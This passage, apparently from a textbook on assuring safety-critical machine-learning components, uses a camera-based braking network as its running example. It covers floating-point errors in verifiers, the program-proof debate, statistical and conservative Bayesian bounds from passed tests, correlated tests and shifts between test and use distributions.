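Apart from any question of realism, a verifier can go wrong by ignoring rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which has limited precision and rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic therefore checks a slightly different network from the one that runs.

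Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited this gap by systematically searching for inputs on which a verifier had wrongly declared a network robust. They also constructed networks whose numbers made another verifier give wrong results. Neither finding measures how often such failures happen by accident, because Jia and Rinard produced them deliberately. But an assessor still needs a calculation to show that rounding is negligible. If an engineer can show that rounding alters a distance by at most a centimetre, proving an error of at most 1.99 metres is enough for the 2-metre contract.

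The competition's organisers ran into the same problem when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years they had accepted small numerical discrepancies, so in principle one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required a counterexample's input to meet the question's conditions exactly. They gave points to a counterexample whose output was within 0.0001 of the required value, but did not use it to overrule another verifier's proof.

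Verifiers also have bugs. Of the 13 entered in 2026, 8 produced at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner settled 3,164 questions and had 1 such result, while an early, unfinished program had 955. On one set of 200 questions about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, a verifier called ACT reported 200 proofs and the overall winner reported 123. ACT may have been better at these questions, or some of its proofs may have been wrong. It had 10 faulty results on other sets, and an unjustified "proved" would probably have gone unnoticed on this one because the set's proposers had removed most questions with known counterexamples. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate, simpler program could check.

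Some of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in the specifications, according to a passage that Faria (2017) quotes on a system safety mailing list. If the specification is wrong, a valid proof can still establish the wrong property.

The best evidence in favour of proof comes from compilers. In 2011, researchers used a program called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and checked whether the results differed. They found bugs in every mainstream compiler they tried. They also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose central parts have a machine-checked proof that they preserve the meaning of a program. The errors they found in it lay outside what the proof covered. In one case, the model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The researchers found no wrong output from the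 proved parts in several years of computing time.

Testing supported the proof where it applied and found errors outside the proof's scope. This is a reason to test the assembled braking car even after someone has proved its controller correct.

### The dispute over what a program proof shows

Proofs about programs are almost as old as programs. According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct, Turing in 1948, by a method that Floyd put in general form in 1967. The method relies on statements that remain true as the program runs, like the invariant in the braking proof. Advocates later made large claims for the method. The computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that one could in principle work out every consequence of running a program from its text by deduction alone.

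De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that program proofs would never give anyone confidence. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after many colleagues have read the proof, restated it, used it and connected it to other results, not by checking a chain of formal steps. Even this process is slow to catch errors. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture, published in 1879, stood for 11 years before Heawood found the flaw. A 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program never goes through this process, because nobody will read it.

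De Millo and colleagues considered having a machine check the proof, and predicted that it would never report "verified" for any real program. The proofs of an operating-system kernel and a compiler have since refuted that prediction. Their argument about readers is also weaker now. A checker examines every proof by the same rules, so people need to scrutinise the checker once rather than read every proof. The verifiers' competition also provides some of the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible, because a rival program can expose a false proof by finding a counterexample.

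Other parts of their argument have held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other can never be a formal proof. They also thought a proof that a program matches its specification is valuable only if the two were produced independently. That objection applies directly to a perception contract fitted to the network's own errors.

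They also warned that designers who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards. They cited the design notes for the programming language Euclid, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. An engineer who treats the braking network's guarantee as proved might similarly decide that the car doesn't need a radar.

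The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered De Millo and colleagues in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later said they had made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions. He thought they had presented a false choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that people can know only from experience what a running program will do, because it is a physical process. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

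In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the angry exchange that followed Fetzer's critique of program verification. Bevier, Smith and Young had replied that physical logic circuits match their mathematical descriptions closely enough to make the gap unimportant. They saw the aim of verification as accurate prediction, not mathematical certainty. Dobson and Randell thought supporters of verification had oversold it, but that Fetzer had also misunderstood what a proof is for. A proof rules out certain kinds of error, so it is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a program will run correctly.

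Barwise answered that program proofs are applied mathematics and share its usual limits. A theorem about a mathematical model holds for the thing modelled only as far as the model fits, and usually only experience can show how well it fits. He used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing the model with the thing modelled. But he saw no more reason to distrust a correct proof about a computer than any other piece of applied mathematics, provided the evidence for the model is as good.

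Fetzer was right that no proof about a physical system is unconditional, but this doesn't make all such proofs equally doubtful. Engineers have extensive experience of processors behaving as their models predict, so applying a proof about a program to the running program usually adds little doubt. The same is true of the arithmetic inside the braking network, once someone has accounted for rounding. We have less reason to trust a model of how a car on a road becomes pixel values in an image, because no such model has a comparable record. Even if a verifier proved a property of the network, the assessor would still need tests to judge whether the images in the proof are like those the camera will see.

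## How many passing tests support how strong a claim

A component that often breaks its specification is unlikely to pass thousands of tests in a row, so a long run of passes puts an upper limit on its violation rate. The calculations in this section assume that the testers drew each test independently from the use distribution and that the component did not change during testing. For the braking network, the testers must have picked each of the 3,000 episodes separately and at random from those that cars will meet on the road. If they chose easier roads, the limits below do not apply to cars in use.

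### The limit from a run of passes

A component with violation rate *p* passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes all *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A braking network that violated its contract in 1 per cent of episodes would have about one chance in 12 trillion of passing all 3,000 tests. At a violation rate of 0.1 per cent the chance would be about 5 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it would be 74 per cent. The test record is therefore overwhelming evidence against a violation rate of 1 per cent, but hardly any against a rate of 0.01 per cent.

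The 95 per cent upper bound is the violation rate at which the chance of passing every test is exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to *e* to the power −*pn*. The equation then gives *pn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 passes, the bound is 0.1 per cent, or 1 episode in 1,000.

A component whose true failure rate is above 3/*n* passes all *n* tests less than 5 per cent of the time. Testers who claim "at most 3/*n*" after every clean run will therefore make that claim for fewer than 1 in 20 of the components whose failure rate is higher. But if a network passes 3,000 tests, that doesn't make it 95 per cent probable that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests.

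For 99 per cent confidence, the multiple is ln 100, or about 4.6, instead of 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same two multiples for software that has run without failure. The table below applies them to the braking network. Its last column assumes that one test car runs day and night and that each episode takes five minutes, including setup.

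| Claimed violation rate | Passes needed, 95% confidence | Passes needed, 99% confidence | Test time, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3½ months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 29 years |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many passes. A manufacturer with a few test cars could support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 episodes, but a claim of below one in a million would need a large fleet or a simulator.

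*n* must be the number of independent tests. Suppose the testers recorded the 3,000 episodes on 100 drives, and the network tended to pass or fail throughout a drive because the light and the road stayed the same. The episodes could then be equivalent to as few as 100 independent tests, which would give a bound of 3 per cent.

### When a test fails

If one of the 3,000 episodes had contained a violation, the bound would rise to about 0.16 per cent. The calculation is the same as before, except that it uses the probability of at most one violation:

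(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The left side adds the chance of no violations to the chance of exactly one. With *n* = 3,000, the solution is *p* = 0.158 per cent. In general, after *k* violations, the upper bound is the violation rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer is 5 per cent. The bound is 0.21 per cent after two violations and 0.26 per cent after three.

This is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to bound a probability from a count of successes and failures. The lower end is found from the chance of *k* or more violations. A two-sided 95 per cent interval allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, so its upper end is higher, at 0.19 per cent after one violation. An assessor who only wants to know whether the rate is low enough can use the one-sided bound of 0.16 per cent.

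A test plan that allows one violation needs about 4,750 episodes to support the original claim of 0.1 per cent. The testers have to choose that plan before they start. If they plan 3,000 episodes and extend the run to 4,750 only if one episode fails, a network with a violation rate of 0.1 per cent has a second chance to pass. This raises its probability of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent, so the confidence level falls below 95 per cent.

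### When the oracle misses violations

Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection for these statistics to be used. If the testers know what fraction of violations their oracle misses, they can correct for it. Suppose the oracle detects each violation with probability *s*. The tests then record violations at a rate of *sp* instead of *p*. A clean run shows that *sp* is at most 3/*n*, so *p* is at most 3/(*sn*). If the oracle misses half the violations, the bound doubles, to 0.2 per cent for the braking network. Returning it to 0.1 per cent would take 6,000 passes.

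The testers can estimate *s* by giving the oracle episodes known to contain violations. If it detects 20 out of 20, the same kind of calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that *s* is at least 0.86. The bound on the network's violation rate then becomes 0.116 per cent, but with only 90 per cent confidence, because either of the two bounds used to calculate it could be wrong.

The 20 known violations also have to resemble the ones the network produces. A mirrored tanker might cause errors in the laser rangefinder as well as the camera. If the oracle counted every violation behind such a tanker as a pass, the bound would not cover those violations, however well the oracle did on the 20 known ones.

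False alarms, in which the oracle fails a correct output, do less damage. They make the network look worse than it is, so the resulting bound is too high rather than too low.

### Failure rates too low to test

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers usually state a failure rate per hour. If failures occur randomly at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of *T* hours without a failure is *e* to the power −*λT*, and the 95 per cent upper bound on *λ* after *T* failure-free hours is about 3/*T*.

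Some critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. Supporting that claim at 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is reasonable. Even at this failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), and each aircraft has many critical systems.

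Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the same case in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered systems whose probability of failure must be between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. With a probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the average wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. The wait for a single copy is longer than the 340,000 years above because the requirement is ten times as strict, at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. It is also an average wait for a failure, not the failure-free time needed for a 95 per cent bound, which at that rate is three times as long.

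The obstacle is how long the tests take, not how many are needed. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system that received only one input a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests take as long as the flight time they represent.

Both papers examine whether engineers can avoid the problem by finding and fixing faults. Reliability growth models use the times between successive failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest fix. In one data set Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after the 40th failure the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. The returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, while the remaining ones take longer to find and fixing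 them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the ten-hour requirement, and finding just the last one would take about 340,000 years.

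Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If each of three versions failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

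Showing that versions almost never fail together is as hard as testing the whole system. Suppose the braking car had a second network, also with a violation rate of 0.1 per cent. If the two failed independently, they would both break the contract in one episode in a million. But 3,000 episodes without a joint violation would support only the claim that the joint rate is at most 0.1 per cent, the same bound as for one network.

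Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their paper after about twenty years and found its basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, compared with once in 10⁷ for the earlier Sizewell B power station. Faster computers allowed far longer tests in simulation, but this made doubts about the test equipment and the oracle more important. Three million passing simulated braking episodes would bound the failure rate in the simulator at one in a million, but one mistake in the code that decides which episodes pass could invalidate that bound.

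They also corrected readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How strong a claim testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do.

### An even chance of as many passes again

The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini includes another way to judge a clean record, which is to ask how long it is likely to continue. The answer needs a prior, a statement of how likely the different violation rates were before the tests. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* passes, the probability that the next *m* tests also pass is then

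(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

To see why, we can treat the violation rate as a random point between 0 and 1 and pick another random point for each test. The component fails a test if the test's point is below the violation rate, which happens with probability equal to that rate. It passes all *n* tests only if the rate is the lowest of the *n* + 1 points, which has probability 1/(*n* + 1). Likewise, it passes *n* + *m* tests with probability 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the chance of *n* + *m* passes by the chance of *n* passes gives the formula.

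After 3,000 passes, the chance that the next episode passes is 3,001 in 3,002. The chance that the next 3,000 all pass is 3,001 in 6,001, just over half. Failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are both still possible. Another 3,000 passes are very unlikely at the first rate and nearly certain at the second.

Littlewood and Strigini derive the equivalent result for a system that runs continuously. After *t* failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. An even chance of surviving the next 10⁹ hours would therefore require 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing. An assessor with good reason to expect a low failure rate would use a different prior and get better odds.

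### Whether a deterministic program can have a failure rate

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. The braking network's numbers are fixed after training, so it is deterministic if its computer always does the arithmetic the same way. Some engineers conclude that the statistics above don't apply to software, because a program is either right or wrong on each input.

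In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, published in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Daniels and Tudor (2022) object to treating software as a Bernoulli process. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure each time, like tosses of one coin. In one of their examples, a program adds 1 to a counter every time it runs, and the counter can't hold a number above 65,535. The program gives the right output 65,535 times, then fails on the next run. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. They also argue that running a million copies for one hour each is no evidence that any copy will run for two hours.

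A program's failures are usually treated as random because its inputs are random. Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect, but point out that its surroundings send it an unpredictable sequence of inputs, so its errors are unpredictable too. Ladkin and Littlewood model the input as a random draw from a distribution. Whether the output is correct depends only on the input, so the failure rate is the probability of drawing an input on which the program fails.

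Suppose a braking network always overestimates the distance behind a mirrored tanker but is otherwise faultless. Its violation rate is then the share of episodes that involve such a tanker. If that share were 1 in 5,000, the network would have about a 55 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. This calculation works even if the network is deterministic.

*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) replies that the counter and leap-year examples violate the method's conditions rather than refute it. An engineer must first define a trial, with a known starting state and a definite outcome, and then show that earlier trials don't affect later ones. The counter carries information from one run to the next, so its runs are not independent. The leap-year program takes the date as an input, and its testers never sampled the date on which it failed.

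Ladkin gives the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor as a case that fits. The shutdown device waits for a danger signal, issues its command and then resets all its memory, so every demand begins from the same state.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, add that there are more general models for systems that don't meet these conditions. They also report that statistical tests eventually supported, with high confidence, the claim that the software in Sizewell B's primary protection system would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. That limit was sufficient because the reactor had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. For the braking network, 3,000 passes support the same limit at 95 per cent confidence.

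Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that refusing to estimate a failure rate can mislead engineers about which parts to improve. He imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup at 10⁻². If the engineers give the program an unrealistically low rate such as 10⁻³¹, C appears to be the only part worth improving. If the program's real rate is 10⁻², and its failures are independent of the backup's, the two fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would have been enough to find the weak point.

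He also shows that the testing can be quick for some programs. His test system ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core could run the 4.6 million tests needed for a rate of one in a million in about four hours. He accepts that real-time software is much harder to test, because its tests can't run faster than the events they represent.

Daniels and Tudor concede that the method may suit some programs that keep no memory between runs. They point out instead that no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, made without the calculations needed to judge its strength.

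The counter and leap-year examples show how easily someone can calculate a failure rate that doesn't apply, not that failure rates are meaningless for software. Suppose the braking network's computer slowly filled its memory and began to delay its reports after ten hours of driving. Tests that restarted the computer before every episode would never reveal this. Ladkin considers a million trials of one copy and one trial each of a million copies to be essentially the same experiment, which is true if the system resets between trials. If a car doesn't restart its computer before every braking episode, the testers need to sample how long the computer has been running, along with the weather and the road.

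### Why no number of passes reaches zero

For any number of passed tests, there is a violation rate above zero at which a component would probably have passed them all. A component with a violation rate of 1 in 20*n* passes *n* tests about 95 per cent of the time, so one with a rate of 1 in 60,000 would probably pass 3,000 tests. The testers could run 60,000 tests to look for violations that rare, but a component with a rate of 1 in 1.2 million would probably pass all of those.

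The exception is a program with few enough inputs to test them all, like the function that takes a date. Ashmore estimates that a 32-core computer could try all 134 million inputs of one small program within a day. For the braking network, tests can support a claim such as "at most 1 violation in 1,000 episodes" or, with enough time and money, "at most 1 in 10,000", but can never support "no violations".

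## What prior knowledge adds to a run of passes

An assessor has to combine the 3,000 passes with a prior to judge how probable it is that the braking network's violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The standard method is Bayesian inference, which multiplies the prior probability of each violation rate by the probability that a network with that rate would produce the observed results. The products are then rescaled to add up to 1, giving the posterior, which is the probability of each rate given those results.

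A full prior assigns a probability to every range of violation rates, and few assessors could defend one in detail. The details matter most when every test passes, because the data then do little to correct a bad prior. In 2011, Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which avoids the need for a full prior. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest posterior confidence that any prior consistent with that belief could give.

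### The least favourable prior

Suppose the assessor's only belief is that the violation rate is at most *e* with probability *t*. The network has passed *n* independent tests, and the assessor wants to support the claim that the rate is at most *p*, where *p* is larger than *e*. Let *A* be the probability that the rate is at most *p* and the network passes every test. Let *B* be the probability that the rate is above *p* and the network passes every test. The posterior confidence in the claim is *A*/(*A* + *B*).

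1. A network with a rate of at most *e* passes every test with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so *A* is at least *t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ.
2. The prior gives rates above *p* a total probability of at most 1 − *t*. A network with such a rate passes every test with probability below (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so *B* is at most (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. Lowering *A* or raising *B* lowers *A*/(*A* + *B*), so the posterior confidence is at least

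*t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

The least favourable prior has two possible rates, *e* with probability *t* and a rate barely above *p* with probability 1 − *t*. This prior matters even if the assessor finds it implausible, because the stated belief doesn't rule it out.

For the braking network, let *e* be 1 in 10,000 and *p* be 1 in 1,000. With *n* = 3,000, (1 − *e*)ⁿ is 0.741 and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 0.0497.

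| Prior confidence in "at most 1 in 10,000" | Posterior confidence in "at most 1 in 1,000" after 3,000 passes | Passes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 5,700 |
| 50% | 94% | 3,300 |
| 80% | 98% | 1,700 |
| 90% | 99% | 830 |

The rows differ only because of their priors. In every row, the 3,000 passes multiply the odds by 0.741/0.0497, or about 15. An assessor who begins at 80 per cent has odds of 4 to 1 and ends at about 60 to 1. One who begins at 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9 and ends at less than 2 to 1. To reach 95 per cent with 3,000 passes, an assessor has to begin at 56 per cent or more.

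No number of passes gives any confidence that the failure rate is below *e*. If the assessor believes only that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, it could be exactly 1 in 10,000, so the method does not support a claim of 1 in 20,000.

### Road tests and the effect of a failure

Early versions of the method covered only records without failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to records with a few failures, because driverless cars sometimes crash. The paper compared the method with a RAND Corporation study that used the ordinary confidence calculation. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By RAND's calculation, showing that driverless cars are at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. Under the paper's method, an assessor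 who is already 90 per cent sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

Once a failure has occurred, the assessor also needs a lower limit on the failure rate. Without one, the 80 per cent belief about the braking network could have been a belief that the network was perfect. A single violation would refute that belief and reduce the conservative confidence to zero. If the assessor is certain that the rate is at least 1 in 500,000, one violation in the 3,000 episodes reduces the posterior confidence from 98 to 14 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent then takes about 7,800 episodes in total, with no further violations.

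*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives similar results for cars. After one fatal accident, supporting a claim of 4.12 fatal accidents per billion miles takes 1.15 billion miles of driving with a uniform prior. With the conservative method it takes 3.88 billion, even for an assessor who started out 90 per cent sure.

A prior that is least favourable for one question may not be conservative for another. Suppose the assessor who began at 10 per cent also wants to know how likely the braking network is to pass the next 3,000 episodes. The two-rate prior above gives 48 per cent. The least favourable prior for this new question gives 36 per cent, because it places the assessor's doubt at a failure rate of about 1 in 1,700 instead of 1 in 1,000. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference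 Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) say that the method's conservatism is relative to the claim, the beliefs, the statistical model and the data.

### A low failure rate or no faults at all

An assessor might instead believe that a component has no faults. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare this with a belief in a low failure rate. A component with no faults never fails, so the chance that a component runs without failure for any number of uses is at least the probability that it has no faults. With any failure rate above zero, that chance falls towards zero as the number of uses increases.

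In one of their examples, a manufacturer sells a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years, or 3 billion trips in all. If a critical system fails on average once in a billion trips, the chance that it never fails in any car is 5 per cent. If the system has a 90 per cent probability of being perfect, that chance is at least 90 per cent. The probability of perfection matters much less for a reactor protection system that faces 60 demands in 30 years, because a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands gives it a 94 per cent chance of never failing.

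Bertolino and Strigini think a claim of perfection can be plausible for a very simple program that engineers have checked thoroughly, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for one kind of failure that a proof rules out. They still want statistical evidence for the claim, such as how many similar programs from the same company turned out to have no defects. Even if they believed a program was perfect, they would still test it, because they couldn't infer from that belief how badly the program would behave if it were faulty. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test could have exposed it.

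A camera network meets neither of their conditions. Its task is complicated, and no proof covers the images it will receive. It learned from a finite set of examples, and an image may not contain enough information to determine the distance, since a small car nearby can look like a larger one further away. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite a comparison of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors, so they build a minimum failure rate above zero into the prior. It is also much easier to defend a belief that the braking network rarely violates its specification than a belief that it never does.

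### When the tests may be correlated

The calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor assign a probability to the tests not being independent. Their model has two unknown quantities, the failure rate and the chance that one failure is followed immediately by another. If that chance is higher than the failure rate, failures tend to cluster, and so do passes. Salako and Zhao then look for the least favourable prior over both quantities.

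In the extreme case of positive correlation, every test has the same result as the first, so a network with a violation rate just above 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing the whole series, however long it is. Suppose the assessor is 80 per cent sure that the braking network's rate is at most 1 in 10,000, but allows a 1 per cent chance that the tests are positively correlated. After 3,000 passes, the assessor can be at least 97 per cent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. This lower bound peaks at about 98 per cent near 5,000 passes, then falls to 80 per cent after 30,000 and 17 per cent after 60,000.

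Passing more tests can, surprisingly, lower confidence in a network. At a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, a network has only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing 60,000 independent tests, so tests that were unlikely to record a failure explain such a record far better. Salako and Zhao suggest that the inputs might all have been easy, or that a faulty oracle might have missed the failures. A network with a much lower violation rate could also produce the record, but the assessor expressed no belief about rates below 1 in 10,000, so the least favourable prior gives them no weight. The sensible response is to look for evidence against the pessimistic explanations, for example by checking the oracle on known violations, rather than to stop testing early.

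In an example from Salako and Zhao, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 4.7 in 100,000. If there is a 0.35 per cent prior chance of positive correlation, the bound at the same confidence rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times as high. This problem largely disappears if the system might be perfect, because perfection would explain a run of passes of any length. A few failures can also help in the long run, because a series with both passes and failures cannot be perfectly correlated.

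### What a coarse failure record hides

A failure record with missing detail can also make the method too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study concerns a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by not stopping a dangerous movement (a false negative). Its failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of these two errors.

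Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, each giving the lowest posterior confidence in one situation. The situations differ in whether the record gives the type of each failure or only counts failures, and in whether the assessor has a lower limit for the total failure rate or for each type separately. In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the failure rate is at most 1.09 in 10 billion. The monitor works without failure until the assessor is 95 per cent confident in a slightly weaker claim. It then fails on the next classification, and they calculate how many further passes would restore the 95 per cent confidence.

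All four theorems give the same answer as long as there are no failures. The table shows what happens when a failure comes after about 900 billion correct classifications.

| Failure record | Lower limit on the failure rate | Further passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Type unknown | Total or each type | About 10 billion |
| Type known | Each type | About 10 trillion |
| Type known | Total only | No number is enough |

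Suppose the failure was a false negative. The assessor's belief in a low total failure rate is compatible with false negatives being almost impossible and nearly all failures being false positives. If the record gives the type of failure, the false negative is strong evidence against that possibility, so confidence falls a long way. If the record shows only "one failure", the calculation leaves out this evidence. Without a lower limit on the rate of each type, the belief could even have been that false negatives never happen, which a single one disproves.

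The calculation uses the prior that is least favourable for the evidence entered, so using it with the coarse record does not guarantee a cautious result. If the failure types are lost, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. For two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

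The thousandfold gap in the table arises partly because the long clean run supported a claim within 1 per cent of the rate the assessor already believed in. For the braking network, the gap is much smaller. Suppose the one violation in 3,000 episodes was an overestimate, and the assessor is sure that overestimates and underestimates each occur in at least 1 episode in a million. Getting back to 95 per cent confidence takes about 7,800 episodes in total if the record omits the type of violation, and about 9,400 if the type is included. Without a lower limit for each type, no number of further passes is enough.

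Recording the type can be difficult because, when a safety monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to reconstruct it from the recorded data. Salako and Muhammad assume in their model that these judgements are correct.

### What could justify the prior for a trained network

The obvious objection is that nobody knows what *t* should be for a trained network. The 90 per cent in the road-testing studies is an illustration. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify those subsystems by conventional methods, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a camera network.

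For classifiers, Salako and Muhammad suggest drawing on independent tests, robustness analyses, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems. Experts would turn this evidence into a probability through a structured procedure, like those used to assess nuclear risks. The procedure makes the experts' judgement easier to examine, but doesn't show that the judgement is right.

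The evidence is hard to convert into a violation rate. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, describe using proofs of a network's robustness to help provide initial confidence, which field data then raise. They also say that measurements from different levels, such as the development environment and the road, are hard to compare and combine. A proof that small changes to a photograph don't change its label doesn't give a rate of violations per braking episode. Earlier tests of the same network are more relevant, but the assessor can't count them both in the prior and among the 3,000 passes.

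The best evidence would be a track record. If a manufacturer had trained 20 earlier networks in the same way, and 16 of them had violated their contracts in at most 1 episode in 10,000, a prior confidence of nearly 80 per cent in the next one would be reasonable. But establishing each rate by testing would take about 30,000 episodes without a violation, so the record would have to come mostly from cars already in use. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting such statistics even for conventional programs, and none of the studies discussed here reports them for trained networks.

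The defence of the method is that anyone who approves a network because it passed its tests already relies on a prior, usually without stating it. This method requires the assessor to state the prior as a single number that others can challenge. That number doesn't have to be high to support a modest claim. An assessor who starts at 20 per cent reaches 95 per cent confidence in "at most 1 in 1,000" after about 4,800 passes, and one who starts at 1 per cent needs 8,400.

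Without a justified high prior, the braking project needs a few thousand extra episodes, provided the tests are independent. If the assessor who begins at 1 per cent also allows a 1 per cent chance that the tests are positively correlated, the conservative confidence never rises above about 31 per cent, however many episodes the network passes.

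## When the test inputs come from a poorly characterised distribution

The braking network's bound of 1 violation in 1,000 episodes applies to cars on the road only if the testers drew their episodes from the use distribution. Few test teams can do that exactly, so an assessor has to find out how the tests differ from use. There are three cases:

- The testers know the use distribution and sample from it. For example, they could pick times and places at random from the records of cars already on the road, and send the test car there. The bound then needs no correction.
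- The testers know the use distribution, but they have tested some conditions too little and others too much. They can correct the bound by calculation.
- The testers do not know the use distribution. Any correction then rests on an assumption about how different it could be from the tests.

### Two bounds on the violation rate in use

Let *p* be the violation rate on the test distribution and *q* the rate on the use distribution. The total variation distance, *D*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of episodes. The episodes in which the network breaks its contract are one such set, so

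*q* ≤ *p* + *D*.

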